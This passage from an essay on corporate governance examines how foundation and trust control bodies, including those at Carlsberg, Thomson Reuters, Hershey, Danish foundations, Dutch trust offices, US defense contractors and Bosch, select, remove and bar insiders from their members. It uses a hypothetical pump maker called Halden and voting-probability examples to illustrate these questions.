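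The third case is the most dangerous, and it would probably never reach the newspapers. The managers carry on with the old plan, and the former executive who devised it doesn't want to call it a mistake. Both loyalties incline him to wait another year, and the company would look harmonious to outsiders. Famous boardroom fights are therefore weak evidence of how often former executives protect their successors, since protected successors don't get into them.

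A trustee's record of dissent is not much of a guide either. Halden's former finance chief could vote to dismiss two chief executives in a row and still be the wrong person to review the foundry. The other trustees would need to consider who made the original decision as well as who his friends are. Both can be reasons for concern at Bosch, where the trust's chair served from 2018 to 2021 on the management board with Christian Fischer, who is now chief executive, and helped to finance investments that the company still runs.

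## Who should choose and remove the members?

A control body can ask candidates about their past decisions and friendships before they join, when rejecting them is much easier than outvoting them later. Who gets to ask depends on how the body's members are chosen.

Suppose Halden's retired judge leaves the trust. The founder's charter could provide for the choice of her successor in four ways.

| Method | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block |
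|---|---|---|---|
| Self-election | The sitting trustees | The sitting trustees | Enough trustees to deny a majority |
| Self-election after consulting management | The trustees, often from names that managers suggest | The sitting trustees | The trustees and, in practice, the managers |
| Choice by an outside appointer | The appointer, or people who send it names | The appointer | Nobody at the company, unless the charter says so |
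| Approval by a public authority | The sitting trustees | The trustees, if the authority agrees | The authority |

Self-election is inexpensive and needs no outsider's cooperation. It can also keep management out, since determined trustees can reject anyone the chief executive suggests. But if the trustees have already grown close to management, nobody outside the body can correct this.

An outside appointer can correct an overlap between trustees and management because it picks the new member itself. A public authority with a power of approval can only reject candidates. If Halden's trustees kept proposing former managers, the authority could reject each one without ever getting an outsider onto the trust, and it would have to justify every decision to people who know the company better.

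### Advice without a vote

A self-electing body is free to ask the chief executive what he thinks of a candidate, so self-election is often hard to distinguish from self-election after consulting management.

The chief executive can influence the choice of trustees long before there is a vacancy. Halden's trustees mostly meet possible successors through the company, among its customers and bankers or, as at Bosch, on its supervisory board, so they are less likely to meet someone who has quarrelled with the managers. When a seat does fall vacant, trustees without staff of their own may let the chief executive's office search for candidates, which allows it to exclude people by leaving them off the shortlist. He can also remark that he would find it hard to work with a particular candidate. If the trustees would rather avoid a fight, that remark amounts to a veto, and it does not appear in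 the minutes.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each vacancy at Halden produces twelve candidates, none of whom has ever worked there. Six are firm and would oppose a bad purchase 90% of the time, while the other six are lenient and would oppose it 50% of the time. The trustees can't tell them apart and choose at random, but the chief executive has dealt with all twelve. The table shows the results once the trust has filled all ten seats this way, if stopping a purchase takes six votes.

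| What the chief executive does each time | Average chance that a trustee opposes a bad purchase | Chance that the trust stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 85% |
| Talks the trustees out of three firm candidates | 63% | 71% |
| Draws up a shortlist of lenient candidates | 50% | 38% |
| Talks the trustees out of three lenient candidates | 77% | 94% |

In every row, all the trustees are outside appointees and the chief executive never votes, so counting insiders would not reveal a problem with any of these trusts.

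The last row is there because managers may give good advice. A chief executive who warns that three candidates never read their papers makes the trust stronger. But the trustees might hear "I don't think she would fit in" from a chief executive who wants a weak trust as well as from one who wants a good one.

Managers also know things that the trustees need to know, such as whether a candidate's own company is about to become a competitor. The trustees could settle on their shortlist first and then ask the managers, in writing, about conflicts of interest. The chief executive could still object, but would have to give a reason in writing and sign it.

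### Carlsberg: professors choose the brewer's owners

The Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen wanted people other than businessmen to look after his foundation, so in 1876 he asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, a learned society, to elect the foundation's board from the Academy's members. Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024) quotes his reason, which was that he thought the Academy was the only institution in Denmark "independent of all foreign, non-scientific motives and influences".

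The Carlsberg Foundation's charter still requires the foundation to keep at least 51 percent of the votes in Carlsberg A/S, the brewing group's parent company, and to draw its five board members from the Academy's domestic members, who elect them for five years. About three-quarters of the Academy's roughly 500 members count as domestic, so about 375 people can both vote and stand for election. The University of Copenhagen's *Professor Jens Hjorth joins the board of directors of the Carlsberg foundation* describes one such election, in October 2021, when a members' meeting chose Hjorth, a professor at the university, to replace another professor who had been on the board since 2010.

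The charter gives the brewer's managers no part in choosing the board. The five sitting board members belong to the Academy and can presumably vote, but five votes out of 375 have little influence. Requiring board members to belong to the Academy also excludes nearly all company insiders, since a retired Carlsberg finance chief would first have to win election to a learned society.

The Academy has two more powers that matter for independence. It must approve the board members' pay, and it must consent to any change in the charter. If an outside appointer lacked the second power, the board could rewrite the charter and start electing its own successors.

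The drawback of this arrangement is that scholars may have little expertise in finance. A chemist may be well placed to understand Jacobsen's instruction to develop the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit", but the board also has to decide how the brewer raises money. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it could hold as little as just over a quarter of the share capital, as long as it kept 51 percent of the votes. The next year Carlsberg used this freedom to issue shares when it joined Heineken in buying Scottish & Newcastle. Under today's rules, such a charter change would need the consent of a society of scholars.

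Having an outside body appoint the members doesn't separate the foundation from the company either. The Carlsberg Foundation has had its own representatives on the brewer's supervisory board, and Carlsberg Foundation (2021) announced a change to that representation. A professor chosen by the Academy can sit on both boards, just as a retired executive can.

### Thomson Reuters: a committee with outsiders on it

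The news agency Reuters belongs to Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company that mainly sells information and software to professionals. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists about 450 million common shares, of which the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, has about 70 percent. Thomson Reuters also has a single Founders Share, held by a separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. Its directors, known as trustees, have a duty to protect principles that date from 1941, including that Reuters must stay free from bias and never fall into the hands of one interest or faction.

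Their power is narrower than that of Bosch's trust, because the Founders Share does not let them elect the company's directors each year. It gives them extra votes when somebody acquires 15 percent of the voting shares or tries to gain control of 30 percent, and they can then generally outvote that buyer. Woodbridge, the present controlling owner, is exempt from these extra votes for as long as the Thomson family controls it. Thomson Reuters also needs the trustees' written consent to sell Reuters News.

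A nomination committee proposes new trustees, and the sitting trustees decide whether to appoint them. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, the committee's members come from several places.

| Seats on the nomination committee | Who chooses the person |
|---|---|
| The trustees' chair and deputy chair | The trustees' own board |
| Three other trustees | The trustees' chair |
| Two people, historically judges of the European Court of Human Rights | The trustees' chair, after consulting the court |
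| Two representatives of the Thomson Reuters board | The company |
| Representatives of British and Australian press associations | The associations |

If the two countries' press associations send one person each, the committee has eleven members, and the chair and the five people the chair picks would be a majority of six. Sitting trustees hold five of the seats, their chair controls the rest of the majority, and the trustees vote on the result. The judges lend the process dignity, and a judge who thought a candidate unsuitable could embarrass the others, but the arrangement is closer to self-election with some outside scrutiny than to the Carlsberg model. It also makes the choice of chair unusually important, and the trustees make that choice themselves. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January that they had appointed the academic lawyer Stephen Toope.

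The company has two representatives among about eleven committee members and no say in the final vote. This formal role for management's side is probably healthier than an informal one, because everybody on the committee knows who the company's representatives are and can discount what they say. At Halden, by contrast, nobody knows how many of the names on a shortlist came from the chief executive.

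The most detailed rules available are in the articles of association published with Reuters Founders Share Company's *Memorandum of Association*, which date from December 1997, before Reuters became part of Thomson Reuters. They barred directors and employees of the Reuters group from serving as trustees, and a trustee who took such a post lost the seat at once. They did not bar former executives, so a Reuters manager could in principle have resigned and become a trustee the next day. That does not seem to have happened recently. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* gives biographies of 15 people, including diplomats, editors, academics and a former theatre director, and none mentions a job at Reuters or Thomson Reuters.

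The 1997 articles also let Reuters block changes to the rules for choosing trustees. Every new trustee had to promise, in a deed addressed to Reuters and the Founders Share Company, that these rules would not change without their prior written consent. The company that the trustees were there to watch therefore had a power that, at Carlsberg, belongs to the outside appointer.

### Getting someone out

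Rules for removing trustees are harder to design than rules for selecting them, because a power to dismiss bad trustees can also be used against inconvenient ones. Suppose four of Halden's ten trustees oppose the chief executive and the other six have grown fond of him. If a simple majority can expel a trustee, the six can remove the four one at a time.

The 1997 Reuters articles made it nearly impossible for the trustees to expel a colleague. When they voted on a removal, anyone who voted against it got one more vote than all the votes in favor combined. If twelve of the fourteen trustees voted to remove someone and one voted against, the motion failed by 13 votes to 12. This rule protects a trustee who stands up to the company from colleagues who side with it, but it equally protects a lazy or compromised trustee who has one ally. In practice, the trustees would have to wait until that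 trustee's term ended and then not renew it.

Carlsberg's system also relies on waiting for terms to end. The foundation's list of the Academy's powers does not include dismissing a board member mid-term, and only one of the five seats comes up for election each year. An Academy that lost faith in the whole board would need three annual elections to replace a majority.

An authority above the control body could act faster. Denmark and Pennsylvania both have one, and the two have behaved very differently.

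### Hershey: an attorney general steps in

The Milton Hershey School Trust pays for a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, and controls the Hershey chocolate company. The Hershey Trust Company acts as trustee. Its board elects its own members, who also manage the school. Unlike Halden's trust, the Hershey trust has a large economic stake. It held roughly 30 percent of the shares and more than 75 percent of the votes when Klick and Sitkoff (2008) studied it in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*.

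In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell control of the company to make the school's money less dependent on chocolate. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community. *Battle Between Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania Turns Bitter* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2002) reported that he asked the Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts in the state, to stop it. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees dropped the plan, and the share price fell to $65.

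Klick and Sitkoff estimated the damage with an event study, which compares a share's price movement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. They estimated that the announcement raised the price by more than 25 percent and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 percent. They put the loss to all shareholders at about $2.7 billion and the cost to the trust at about $850 million.

Hansmann and Thomsen are unconvinced, pointing out that this is one event at one company and that Hershey strongly outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trust had been ruining the company, but it is less convincing about the sale. A well-run company can still be worth more to a buyer, and a school with more than half of its wealth in a single company is taking a risk it could avoid.

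The case is awkward for both sides of the debate over who should supervise a control body. The trustees wanted to sell, which is among the most unwelcome things a controlling owner can do to managers, so they were not protecting management. The public official who was supposed to protect the schoolchildren's interests sided with the town, whose residents could vote for him.

Over the next decade the complaints were about the trustees themselves. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general, had reportedly received about $500,000 a year from seats on three related boards, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. Pay that high makes a dual seat a kind of financial interest, because a trustee may have a lot to lose by annoying whoever appoints people to the seats.

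In 2013 a new attorney general, Kathleen Kane, ended a long investigation with an agreement. It cleared the trustees of breaching their duties but changed the rules:

- No more than three trustees could sit on the chocolate company's board, and no more than one on the board of the related resorts company. Nobody could sit on both.
- Trustees would earn $30,000 a year, plus $4,500 for each long board meeting, with extra for chairing.
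- Trustees and their families could not give money to candidates for attorney general or for judge of the Orphans' Court.

The ban on donations is the most interesting of these because it protects the supervisor from the influence of the people it supervises. Kane's office had also looked into a $15,000 payment by the trust to sponsor a Republican State Committee event, which it attributed to an invoicing error.

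A second agreement followed three years later. By then the trustees had spent more than $3.6 million on lawyers to investigate possible insider trading by two trustees and a former chair's role in getting his son an internship with one of the trust's investment managers. *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* (Nonprofit Issues) reports that the lawyers cleared everyone. The agreement required five of the ten trustees to retire by the end of 2016 or 2017, according to the attorney general's press release, carried by FOX43 (2016). It also limited service to ten years, with a possible extra year, and raised the pay limit to $110,000, or $80,000 for a trustee who also sat on the board of the chocolate or resorts company.

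The agreement kept the cap of three dual seats, which is one more than Hansmann and Thomsen's test of board separation allows. But it also aimed to enlarge the board to 13. Three out of 13 is 23 percent, which would put Hershey in the low-overlap group that did best in Denmark.

The 2016 agreement changed much less about who chooses the members. The trust had nine openings, by Fortune's (2016) count, and hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to help fill them. The sitting trustees still chose the new members, but they had to give the attorney general's office 30 days' notice of each candidate, with a résumé and an account of any relationship to the existing trustees. The press release mentions no similar account of ties to the chocolate company's managers.

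The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016) reports that critics doubted another settlement would help because, they said, questionable spending had continued after those of 2003 and 2013. If they are right, one plausible reason is that each agreement limited what the trustees could do but still let them choose their successors. By 2016 the state had at least begun removing trustees.

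### Denmark: a regulator that almost never acts

Danish law gives regulators a similar power, but only for gross violations. Two government offices check that foundations obey the law, make basic disclosures and keep to their charters, but they cannot intervene in business decisions. In 2013, Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case, a foundation created to escape creditors, which was so unusual that the Danish parliament debated it. Private parties generally have no standing to sue directors for managing badly.

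A Danish regulator could not have blocked the Hershey sale on the grounds that it would hurt a town, unless the charter forbade the sale. It also could not have forced out five trustees for serving too long or because the board had wasted money on lawyers. Danish foundations are therefore better protected from politicians seeking election, and their directors are harder for anyone to remove.

Neither authority has concentrated on the main danger here, that a control body may become too close to management. A Danish board that agreed with every chief executive for twenty years would not have committed a gross violation. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office stressed that its 2016 investigation concerned the trust's compliance with the 2013 agreement, not the chocolate company. A regulator can check pay, tenure and property deals, but it can hardly fine a member for agreeing with management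 too often.

### When the appointer is uninterested or captured

An outside appointer moves the problem of independence up a level, since somebody now has to care whether the appointer does its job.

An outside appointer may not be interested in the job. Klick and Sitkoff argue that supervising charities offers an elected attorney general little political reward, and Hershey fits that pattern fairly well. The office acted when the trust was in the newspapers or when thousands of local voters were angry. A learned society could lose interest too, since few of the Academy's 375 electors can have much reason to study a brewer's accounts, and busy professors would find it easiest to re-elect the sitting members. If the appointer is uninterested, the people most eager to influence the choice are the sitting members and the company's managers, who have their own views on which candidates would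 fit in.

An appointer may also have interests of its own. The Academy elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board, which sets the size of the Academy's yearly grant from the foundation. The Academy also has free use of part of the foundation's headquarters. The foundation funds research in the sciences and humanities too, so some electors may hope for grants from the people they elect. These benefits could make the Academy slow to remove a generous board. They give the brewer's managers much less influence, though, because the money comes from the foundation's board.

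Suppose Halden's founder had asked the rector of the local technical university to choose the trustees, and Halden's managers give the university €2 million a year for research on pumps. The chief executive could influence the choice of trustees without ever calling one. He could raise or cut the research budget, and the rector would understand why. Outsiders would see an independent academic choosing independent trustees, so they should find out who funds the university before trusting such an arrangement.

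The appointer's interests may also change over time. When Reuters adopted its 1997 articles, newspaper associations had nominated seven of the twelve trustees. Two British associations owned Reuters when it adopted its principles in 1941, and newspapers were its customers. They had good reason to want news that was unbiased and perhaps also cheap. The move to a nomination committee reduced the newspapers' role but did not end it. In October 2025 the trustees added Emma Cowdroy, chief executive of Australian Associated Press, whose group had appointed a member of the 1997 committee. Customers like these are still more likely to resist the company's managers than to protect them.

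The appointer can also fail because of its own problems. Kane's is not the only name on the 2016 Hershey agreement because she was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and the state had suspended her law license. Her office announced the agreement, and she was later convicted and resigned. Career lawyers in the charities section kept the work going. A founder who gives the power of appointment to one official, however respectable, relies on every future holder of that post.

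One defense against poor appointments is to let a few independent members act without the others' agreement. Under the 1997 Reuters articles, any two trustees could have the Founders Share's votes cast against an attempt to weaken the share.

On the earlier assumptions, a Halden trust with three insiders and seven outsiders stops a bad purchase 33 percent of the time when that takes six votes. If any two trustees could block a purchase, they would stop a bad one more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two of the seven outsiders would also wrongly object to a good purchase about 67 percent of the time, so no company could run its ordinary business under that rule. The rule makes more sense for a sale of the whole company, because the trustees can reconsider a mistaken refusal the next year but cannot undo a mistaken sale.

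## Which rules bar insiders, and whom would they exclude at Bosch?

Halden's founder could have added one sentence to her charter barring anyone who had worked for Halden from sitting on the trust. The other trustees would then not have had to weigh the former finance chief's application.

To write that sentence, the founder would have to decide whether a seat on the supervisory board counts as working for Halden, and whether a summer job in 1994 does. She might want the ban to lapse after some years, or to cover only some of the ten seats. Someone would also need the power to enforce the ban if the trustees chose to ignore it.

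Rule-makers have made these choices very differently. One rule in the table applies only to the Reuters trustees, and another only to the Hershey trust.

| Rule | Whom it bars | For how long | Seats it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch code, on trust offices | Current and former members of either company board, employees, permanent advisers | Indefinitely after a board seat, otherwise while in the post | All | No, but companies should explain departures |
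| Danish Act on foundations | Executives of the company | While in the post | Chair and deputy chair | Yes |
| Danish recommendation on dual seats | Directors and executives of the company | While in the post | More than half | No, but foundations must explain departures |
| Danish recommendation on independence | Executives, senior staff, auditors, business partners and others | Usually one to five years after the tie ends | At least a third | No, but foundations must explain departures |
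| US defense rules for proxy holders and voting trustees | Anyone previously involved with the company, its affiliates or its foreign owner | Indefinitely | All | Yes, for companies that need a security clearance |
| Reuters articles of 1997 | Directors and employees of the group | While in the post | All | Yes |
| Hershey settlement of 2016 | Directors of the chocolate company | While in the post | All but three | Yes |

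### Dutch trust offices

A Dutch company can place its shares with a trust office, a separate body that holds and votes them. Investors buy depositary receipts, which entitle them to the dividends. The Dutch Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for listed companies, accepts this arrangement as a way to keep a small group from controlling decisions at poorly attended shareholder meetings. But if managers can fill the trust office with friends, they can also use it to defeat any bidder. The code therefore rejects depositary receipts as a takeover defense and recommends that the trust office operate independently of the company.

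Under the 2025 edition of the code, nobody who sits or has ever sat on the company's management or supervisory board should join the trust office's board, and neither should the company's employees or permanent advisers. The code is less strict about the company's own supervisory board, where a former manager can count as independent after five years. A plausible reason is that shareholders can vote out a weak supervisory board, whereas a trust office's board appoints its own successors and the office may hold most of the votes.

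The ban does not cover managers below board level. If Halden were Dutch, its former finance chief could never join the trust office, because he sat on the management board. But the head of its pump plant, who spent thirty years there without reaching the management board, could join the day after she retired. She might be just as attached to the company as he is, and as reluctant to see the plant close.

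The code also recommends that the company give the trust office only information it has made public, so a Dutch trust office is supposed to have neither insiders nor inside information. This is workable because any receipt holder who wants to vote can ask the trust office for a proxy, which it should always grant. The trust office's own votes therefore matter mainly when investors don't ask for proxies. At Bosch, the charity that owns almost all of the capital has no votes to reclaim, so nobody else can outvote the trust if it is badly informed.

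The Dutch rule isn't binding. According to the Monitoring Committee Corporate Governance Code, a listed company must either apply each provision or explain in its management report why it departs from it. The rule on trust offices may be weaker still, because the code lets a company's boards disregard the duty to apply or explain where a provision concerns shareholders whose behavior they cannot influence, and a trust office is a shareholder. A company whose trust office appointed a retired executive could perhaps argue that it did not have to explain the appointment.

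Dutch companies generally report that they follow the code. SEO Economisch Onderzoek's *Naleving corporate governance code* (2016) put overall compliance at 97 percent. Companies applied the provisions in 95 percent of cases and explained a departure in another 2 percent. That figure covers the whole code, including executive pay, and doesn't measure how many trust offices have former executives on their boards.

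### A short ban and two quotas in Denmark

A Danish foundation has no owners, so no shareholders' meeting can replace a weak board. Denmark's committee on foundation governance, Komitéen for god Fondsledelse, reasons in *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025* (2025) that the board must therefore be able to check itself and judge its present and past decisions impartially. Halden's former finance chief would struggle to judge the past decisions impartially, because one of them concerns his foundry.

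Under the Danish Act on commercial foundations (Retsinformation, 2025), an executive of a company that the foundation controls cannot be chair or deputy chair of the foundation's board unless the regulator makes an exception. The executive can still be an ordinary board member.

The Act also forbids the company's managers and directors to appoint members of the foundation's board. Read literally, this would stop anyone who sits on both boards from voting on new members of a self-electing foundation board. Danish practice is evidently looser, because the committee treats a foundation whose entire board also sits on the company's board as something to explain rather than a breach of the law. The rule is more clearly aimed at preventing a company from choosing its own controllers.

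Parliament has since amended the Act. The changes took effect in September 2026 and affect about 1,300 foundations, according to *Fonde får friere tøjler* (Eisenberg, 2026). Deloitte's *Høringsudkast til ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde mv* (2025) describes the draft as mainly loosening the rules and giving boards more responsibility. Its examples, such as grants, valuation reports and charter amendments, have little to do with who may sit on a board.

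The committee's recommendations go further than the Act. One is that most members of a foundation's board should not also be directors or executives of the company the foundation controls. The committee thinks a foundation can oversee a company and its managers only if different people do the two jobs. It makes an exception for a wholly owned holding company with no operations of its own, since such a company has no business to oversee.

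This recommendation would allow four of Halden's ten trustees to hold dual seats. Hansmann and Thomsen's test allows two, and the Danish companies with the best returns had less overlap than the recommendation permits.

The other recommendation is that at least a third of the board, leaving out any members whom employees elect, should be independent. A member normally fails the committee's test if he or she:

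- is an executive or senior employee of the foundation or an important company it controls, or was one in the past three years;
- received large payments from either in the past five years, other than the fee for serving on the foundation's board;
- had a significant business relationship with either in the past year, for example as a customer, supplier or shareholder;
- works for the auditor of either, or did so in the past three years;
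- is close family of someone who isn't independent, or is otherwise especially close to such a person.

The list also includes founders, major donors, people who run organizations that receive large grants from the foundation, and long-serving members of its board.

The Danish quota for independent board members has become stricter. *Anbefalinger for god fondsledelse*, an early draft from the Danish business ministry, called only for "a share" of independent members. A later reporting form, filled in by the Danish building foundation Bygningsfonden, required three on a board of nine to eleven. Under the 2025 text, a board of ten needs four.

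Independent members with only a third of the seats cannot stop anything by majority vote on their own. Suppose Halden's trust has four independent members and six who always back management. If stopping a purchase takes six votes, the four can never do it. If each of the six instead dissents one time in five, and each independent member still opposes a bad purchase 70 percent of the time, the trust stops it about 13 percent of the time.

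The quota helps much more when a minority can block a decision. If any three trustees could stop the purchase, the four independent members would stop a bad one about 65 percent of the time, even if the other six always voted with management. They would wrongly block a good one about 8 percent of the time. The Danish recommendation doesn't include this right, so its value depends largely on whether the independent members can persuade the others.

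### What does 85 percent compliance mean?

Danish foundations must report every year on each recommendation. A board that departs from one must explain why and describe what it does instead. The regulator can demand a better answer if the board fails to address a recommendation or gives an obviously groundless explanation, but the board remains free not to follow the recommendation.

*Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025) reports that overall compliance was 85 percent in 2024, that it was highest among large foundations, and that it has been rising. The overall figure is of little use for measuring overlap, because the list in force that year had 17 recommendations, covering subjects such as communication, pay and age limits. A foundation that ignored the two on dual seats and independence but followed the other 15 would have scored 88 percent, above the average.

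The Bikuben Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation* (2020) states that no member of its board sits on the board or in the management of its three subsidiaries. By contrast, SEF's *Redegørelse for god fondsledelse 2024* (2026) states that the foundation's board also serves as the board of each subsidiary, which it has considered the most practical arrangement. The foundation ran its business directly until 2000, when the law allowed it to work through subsidiaries.

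This explanation mostly describes how the overlap arose and doesn't address how the directors avoid assessing their own work. It is still a genuine explanation, and probably enough to satisfy the regulator. In 2023 SEF's board began to reconsider the arrangement, with a new composition expected in 2025. It cited skills, diversity and gender balance, so Danish foundations may reduce overlap for reasons unrelated to independence.

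According to PwC's *Fonde Live 2025* (2025), conflicts of interest and independence are now a special focus for the Danish Business Authority. But the foundation's own board decides which of its members are independent. The committee tells boards to consider the reality of a relationship and not just its form, which is sensible advice but leaves a complacent board plenty of discretion.

### American defense contractors

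American defense rules are stricter because they address a different danger. A foreign company that buys an American contractor handling military secrets would normally gain the power to choose the contractor's directors, and might get access to the secrets through them. The government doesn't want to forbid all such purchases, so it gives the voting power to someone other than the foreign owner.

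Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps the shares, but American citizens approved by the government vote them. A voting trust agreement also transfers legal title to the trustees. In both cases, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the owner gives up most ownership rights. A proxy holder therefore resembles a partner in Bosch's trust, since both hold votes that someone else paid for.

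DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a page from the Pentagon's industrial security agency, requires proxy holders and trustees to be US citizens living in the country, eligible for a security clearance, and "completely 'disinterested' individuals" with no prior involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the foreign owner. The rule has no cooling-off period, so someone who worked for the foreign owner twenty years ago is still ineligible.

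The foreign owner still nominates the candidates, as lawyers at Holland & Knight (2024) explain, but the agency vets and approves them in advance, and any past financial involvement disqualifies them. Nominees had to complete a questionnaire, according to the Defense Security Service's *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees*. An owner could presumably still look for somebody agreeable, since a questionnaire about past ties doesn't test temperament.

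The Department of Defense (2014) requires these people to oversee the contractor and provide business management, and they also sit on its board. The American rules thus ban past ties but put the same people on both bodies. The Danish recommendation on dual seats would allow a former executive who gives up every post at the company, whereas the American rules would exclude him but accept someone with no past ties who joined both bodies at once.

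The rules also vary with the foreign owner's power. According to a comparison by NDIA, a defense industry association, an owner with a minority stake and a right to representation may have its own representatives, called inside directors, on the board if outside directors balance them. Where the owner has a majority or effective control, a special security agreement still allows inside directors as long as outside directors outnumber them, while a proxy agreement allows no inside directors.

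### Bosch's ten partners under each rule

None of these rules applies to Bosch, an unlisted German company, but applying them anyway shows how much the result depends on the definition of an insider. The next table applies them to the ten partners at the end of 2024. For the American rules, it leaves out nationality and security clearance and uses each partner's ties when he or she joined the trust.

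| Rule | Partners it would bar | Who could remain |
|---|---|---|
| No executive as chair or deputy (Danish Act) | None | All ten |
| No serving executives | 2: Hartung, Fischer | The other eight |
| No serving or former executives | 3: Hartung, Fischer, Asenkerschbaumer | The other seven |
| More than half without a company post (Danish recommendation) | 5 of the 9 who held one | Guzzella and four others |
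| No prior involvement (US defense rules) | At least 7 | At most Guzzella, Spuhler and Veit |
| No serving directors or employees (Reuters, 1997) | 9, unless they gave up the company post | Guzzella |
| No current or former board members (Dutch code) | 9, permanently | Guzzella, if he never sat on either board |

A rule that barred only executives would remove three partners and leave a majority of people from elsewhere. The Dutch code would remove nine, because it treats the supervisory board as part of the company to be controlled. It would exclude Christof Bosch, Renate Köcher and Peter Spuhler as well as Stefan Hartung.

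Lino Guzzella's position is less certain than the table suggests. Bosch's list of board members covers only 2024, when he was on neither board. He had belonged to the trust since at least January 2018, but the list doesn't show whether he sat on the supervisory board before 2024. If he did, the Dutch rule would leave nobody eligible.

The Reuters and Dutch rules bar the same nine people. Under the Reuters rule, seven of them could have stayed in the trust by leaving the supervisory board. Resigning wouldn't help under the Dutch rule, which bars former board members too. The Dutch rule would also end Bosch's habit of choosing partners who have already served on the supervisory board, as Köcher, Elgar Fleisch and Michael Kaschke had.

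Those three would fail the American test for the same reason. So would the three current and former executives, and Christof Bosch because of his family's shareholding. Eberhard Veit and Spuhler might pass, but someone would first have to check any previous business they had with Bosch. Both came from engineering companies, which could easily have bought from Bosch or sold to it.

The Danish independence quota gives the least predictable result. Bosch's trust would need four independent members, and Hartung and Christian Fischer clearly wouldn't qualify. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer left the management board on December 31, 2021, so the three-year limit ran out at the end of 2024, but his pay as an executive would count against him for two more years. It is unclear whether the founder's descendant would qualify, since the founder died in 1942.

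That leaves six people who made their careers elsewhere, five of whom sat on Bosch's supervisory board. The committee invites each board to consider whether a member with a dual seat can be independent, so the trust's result would depend on its partners' own judgment. If they decided that such members can be independent, the trust would have at least six independent partners and pass comfortably. Otherwise it would have only Guzzella and fail badly.

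The committee recommends that Danish foundations state each year whether each board member counts as independent. Bosch's annual report contains no such assessment. Adding one would take very little effort, and readers could then challenge it.

### Getting round a ban

A waiting period works only if it outlasts the tie it is meant to weaken. The two-year wait in the German code's independence test would have kept Asenkerschbaumer out of the trust until January 2024. The three-year wait in the Danish test would have kept him out until January 2025, and the Dutch code's five-year wait for supervisory boards until January 2027.

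Any of these would have stopped him from moving directly into judging his recent colleagues, but they would do less to stop him from judging his own decisions. Suppose Halden's foundry takes two years to build and another four to show whether it can earn a profit. A finance chief who proposed it in his last year could join the trust three years later, just as the trustees start to question it.

Most of the rules in the table concern seats, so they don't apply to people who attend meetings without one. The Dutch code keeps the company's permanent advisers off the board of a trust office, but it doesn't stop that board from inviting a retired chief executive to its meetings. Its membership rule would bar Volkmar Denner from a seat but not from his role as a guest. This gap matters because people can have influence without an executive post, as Hans Merkle did when he held up the writing of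 Bosch's history.

The American rules come closer to covering this kind of influence because they regulate contact as well as seats. Slides from FISWG (2025), an industrial security working group in Florida, show no direct interaction between a company under a proxy agreement and the foreign owner's other businesses. The company also needs a written plan for operations involving its affiliates. A control body could adopt a milder version by recording who attended each meeting, who advised on each decision and which executives spoke to members beforehand.

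Business ties are easier to define than influence, but rules can still allow them. Suppose one of Halden's trustees owns a factory that sells Halden €3 million of bearings each year. She isn't independent under the Danish test, so she doesn't count towards the quota, but she can keep her seat if enough other trustees qualify.

In 2025 the Danish committee also began recommending that foundations disclose significant transactions with companies in which their board members, or the members' close relatives, have a management role or at least 5 percent of the shares. This covers only the foundation's own transactions. The trustee's factory sells to Halden, not to Halden's trust, so her contract would not have to be disclosed under the recommendation.

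Similarly, if Gerd Chrzanowski's company had done significant business with Bosch, he would have counted as not independent under the Danish quota but would not have had to leave. Bosch and Chrzanowski went further than the quota required and ended his membership as a precaution.

Rules on friendships are even harder to apply. The Danish test goes further than most by covering anyone especially close to a person who isn't independent. But people don't register their friendships, and the board members who have to decide whether one is too close may be friends with the same person. The Oracle committee's links through Stanford came to light because a judge made its members prove their independence, and no judge examines an ordinary Danish foundation board that way.

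### What a ban costs

These rules reduce the number of people who qualify. Suppose Halden's trustees can think of forty people who understand the pump business and would be willing to serve. Twelve have worked for Halden. Ten more buy from it, supply it or compete with it, and another six have sat on its supervisory board or are close to someone who has. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they leave twelve candidates for ten seats, and the trustees still have to judge whether those twelve are good enough.

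A company the size of Bosch has a much larger pool of candidates, and it has already filled six of its ten seats with people from elsewhere. Finding three more shouldn't be difficult, but finding nine at once would be, and the new partners would know much less about the company than the old ones did. Bosch could spread the change over several years, since its partners serve fixed terms.

A complete ban also deprives the outsiders of colleagues who know the business. At Halden, ten outsiders would still do better than a trust with three insiders who always back management, unless losing the insiders cut each outsider's chance of opposing a bad purchase from 70 percent to about 48 percent. That is a large drop, but it is possible in a technical business where the outsiders depend on managers for all their information.

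The Danish profit figures were lowest where the two boards had no members in common, which is weak evidence for the same concern. A Dutch-style ban would put Bosch in that group. A ban on current and former executives would not, because the remaining partners could still sit on the supervisory board and hear the managers' reports.

A binding rule also needs an enforcer, which in the United States is a government agency. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) predicts that a proposed extension of the defense rules will bring a large increase in reviews, and doubts remain about how the agency will cope. Military secrets may justify vetting every candidate, but it is less clear who would pay for that at a pump maker.

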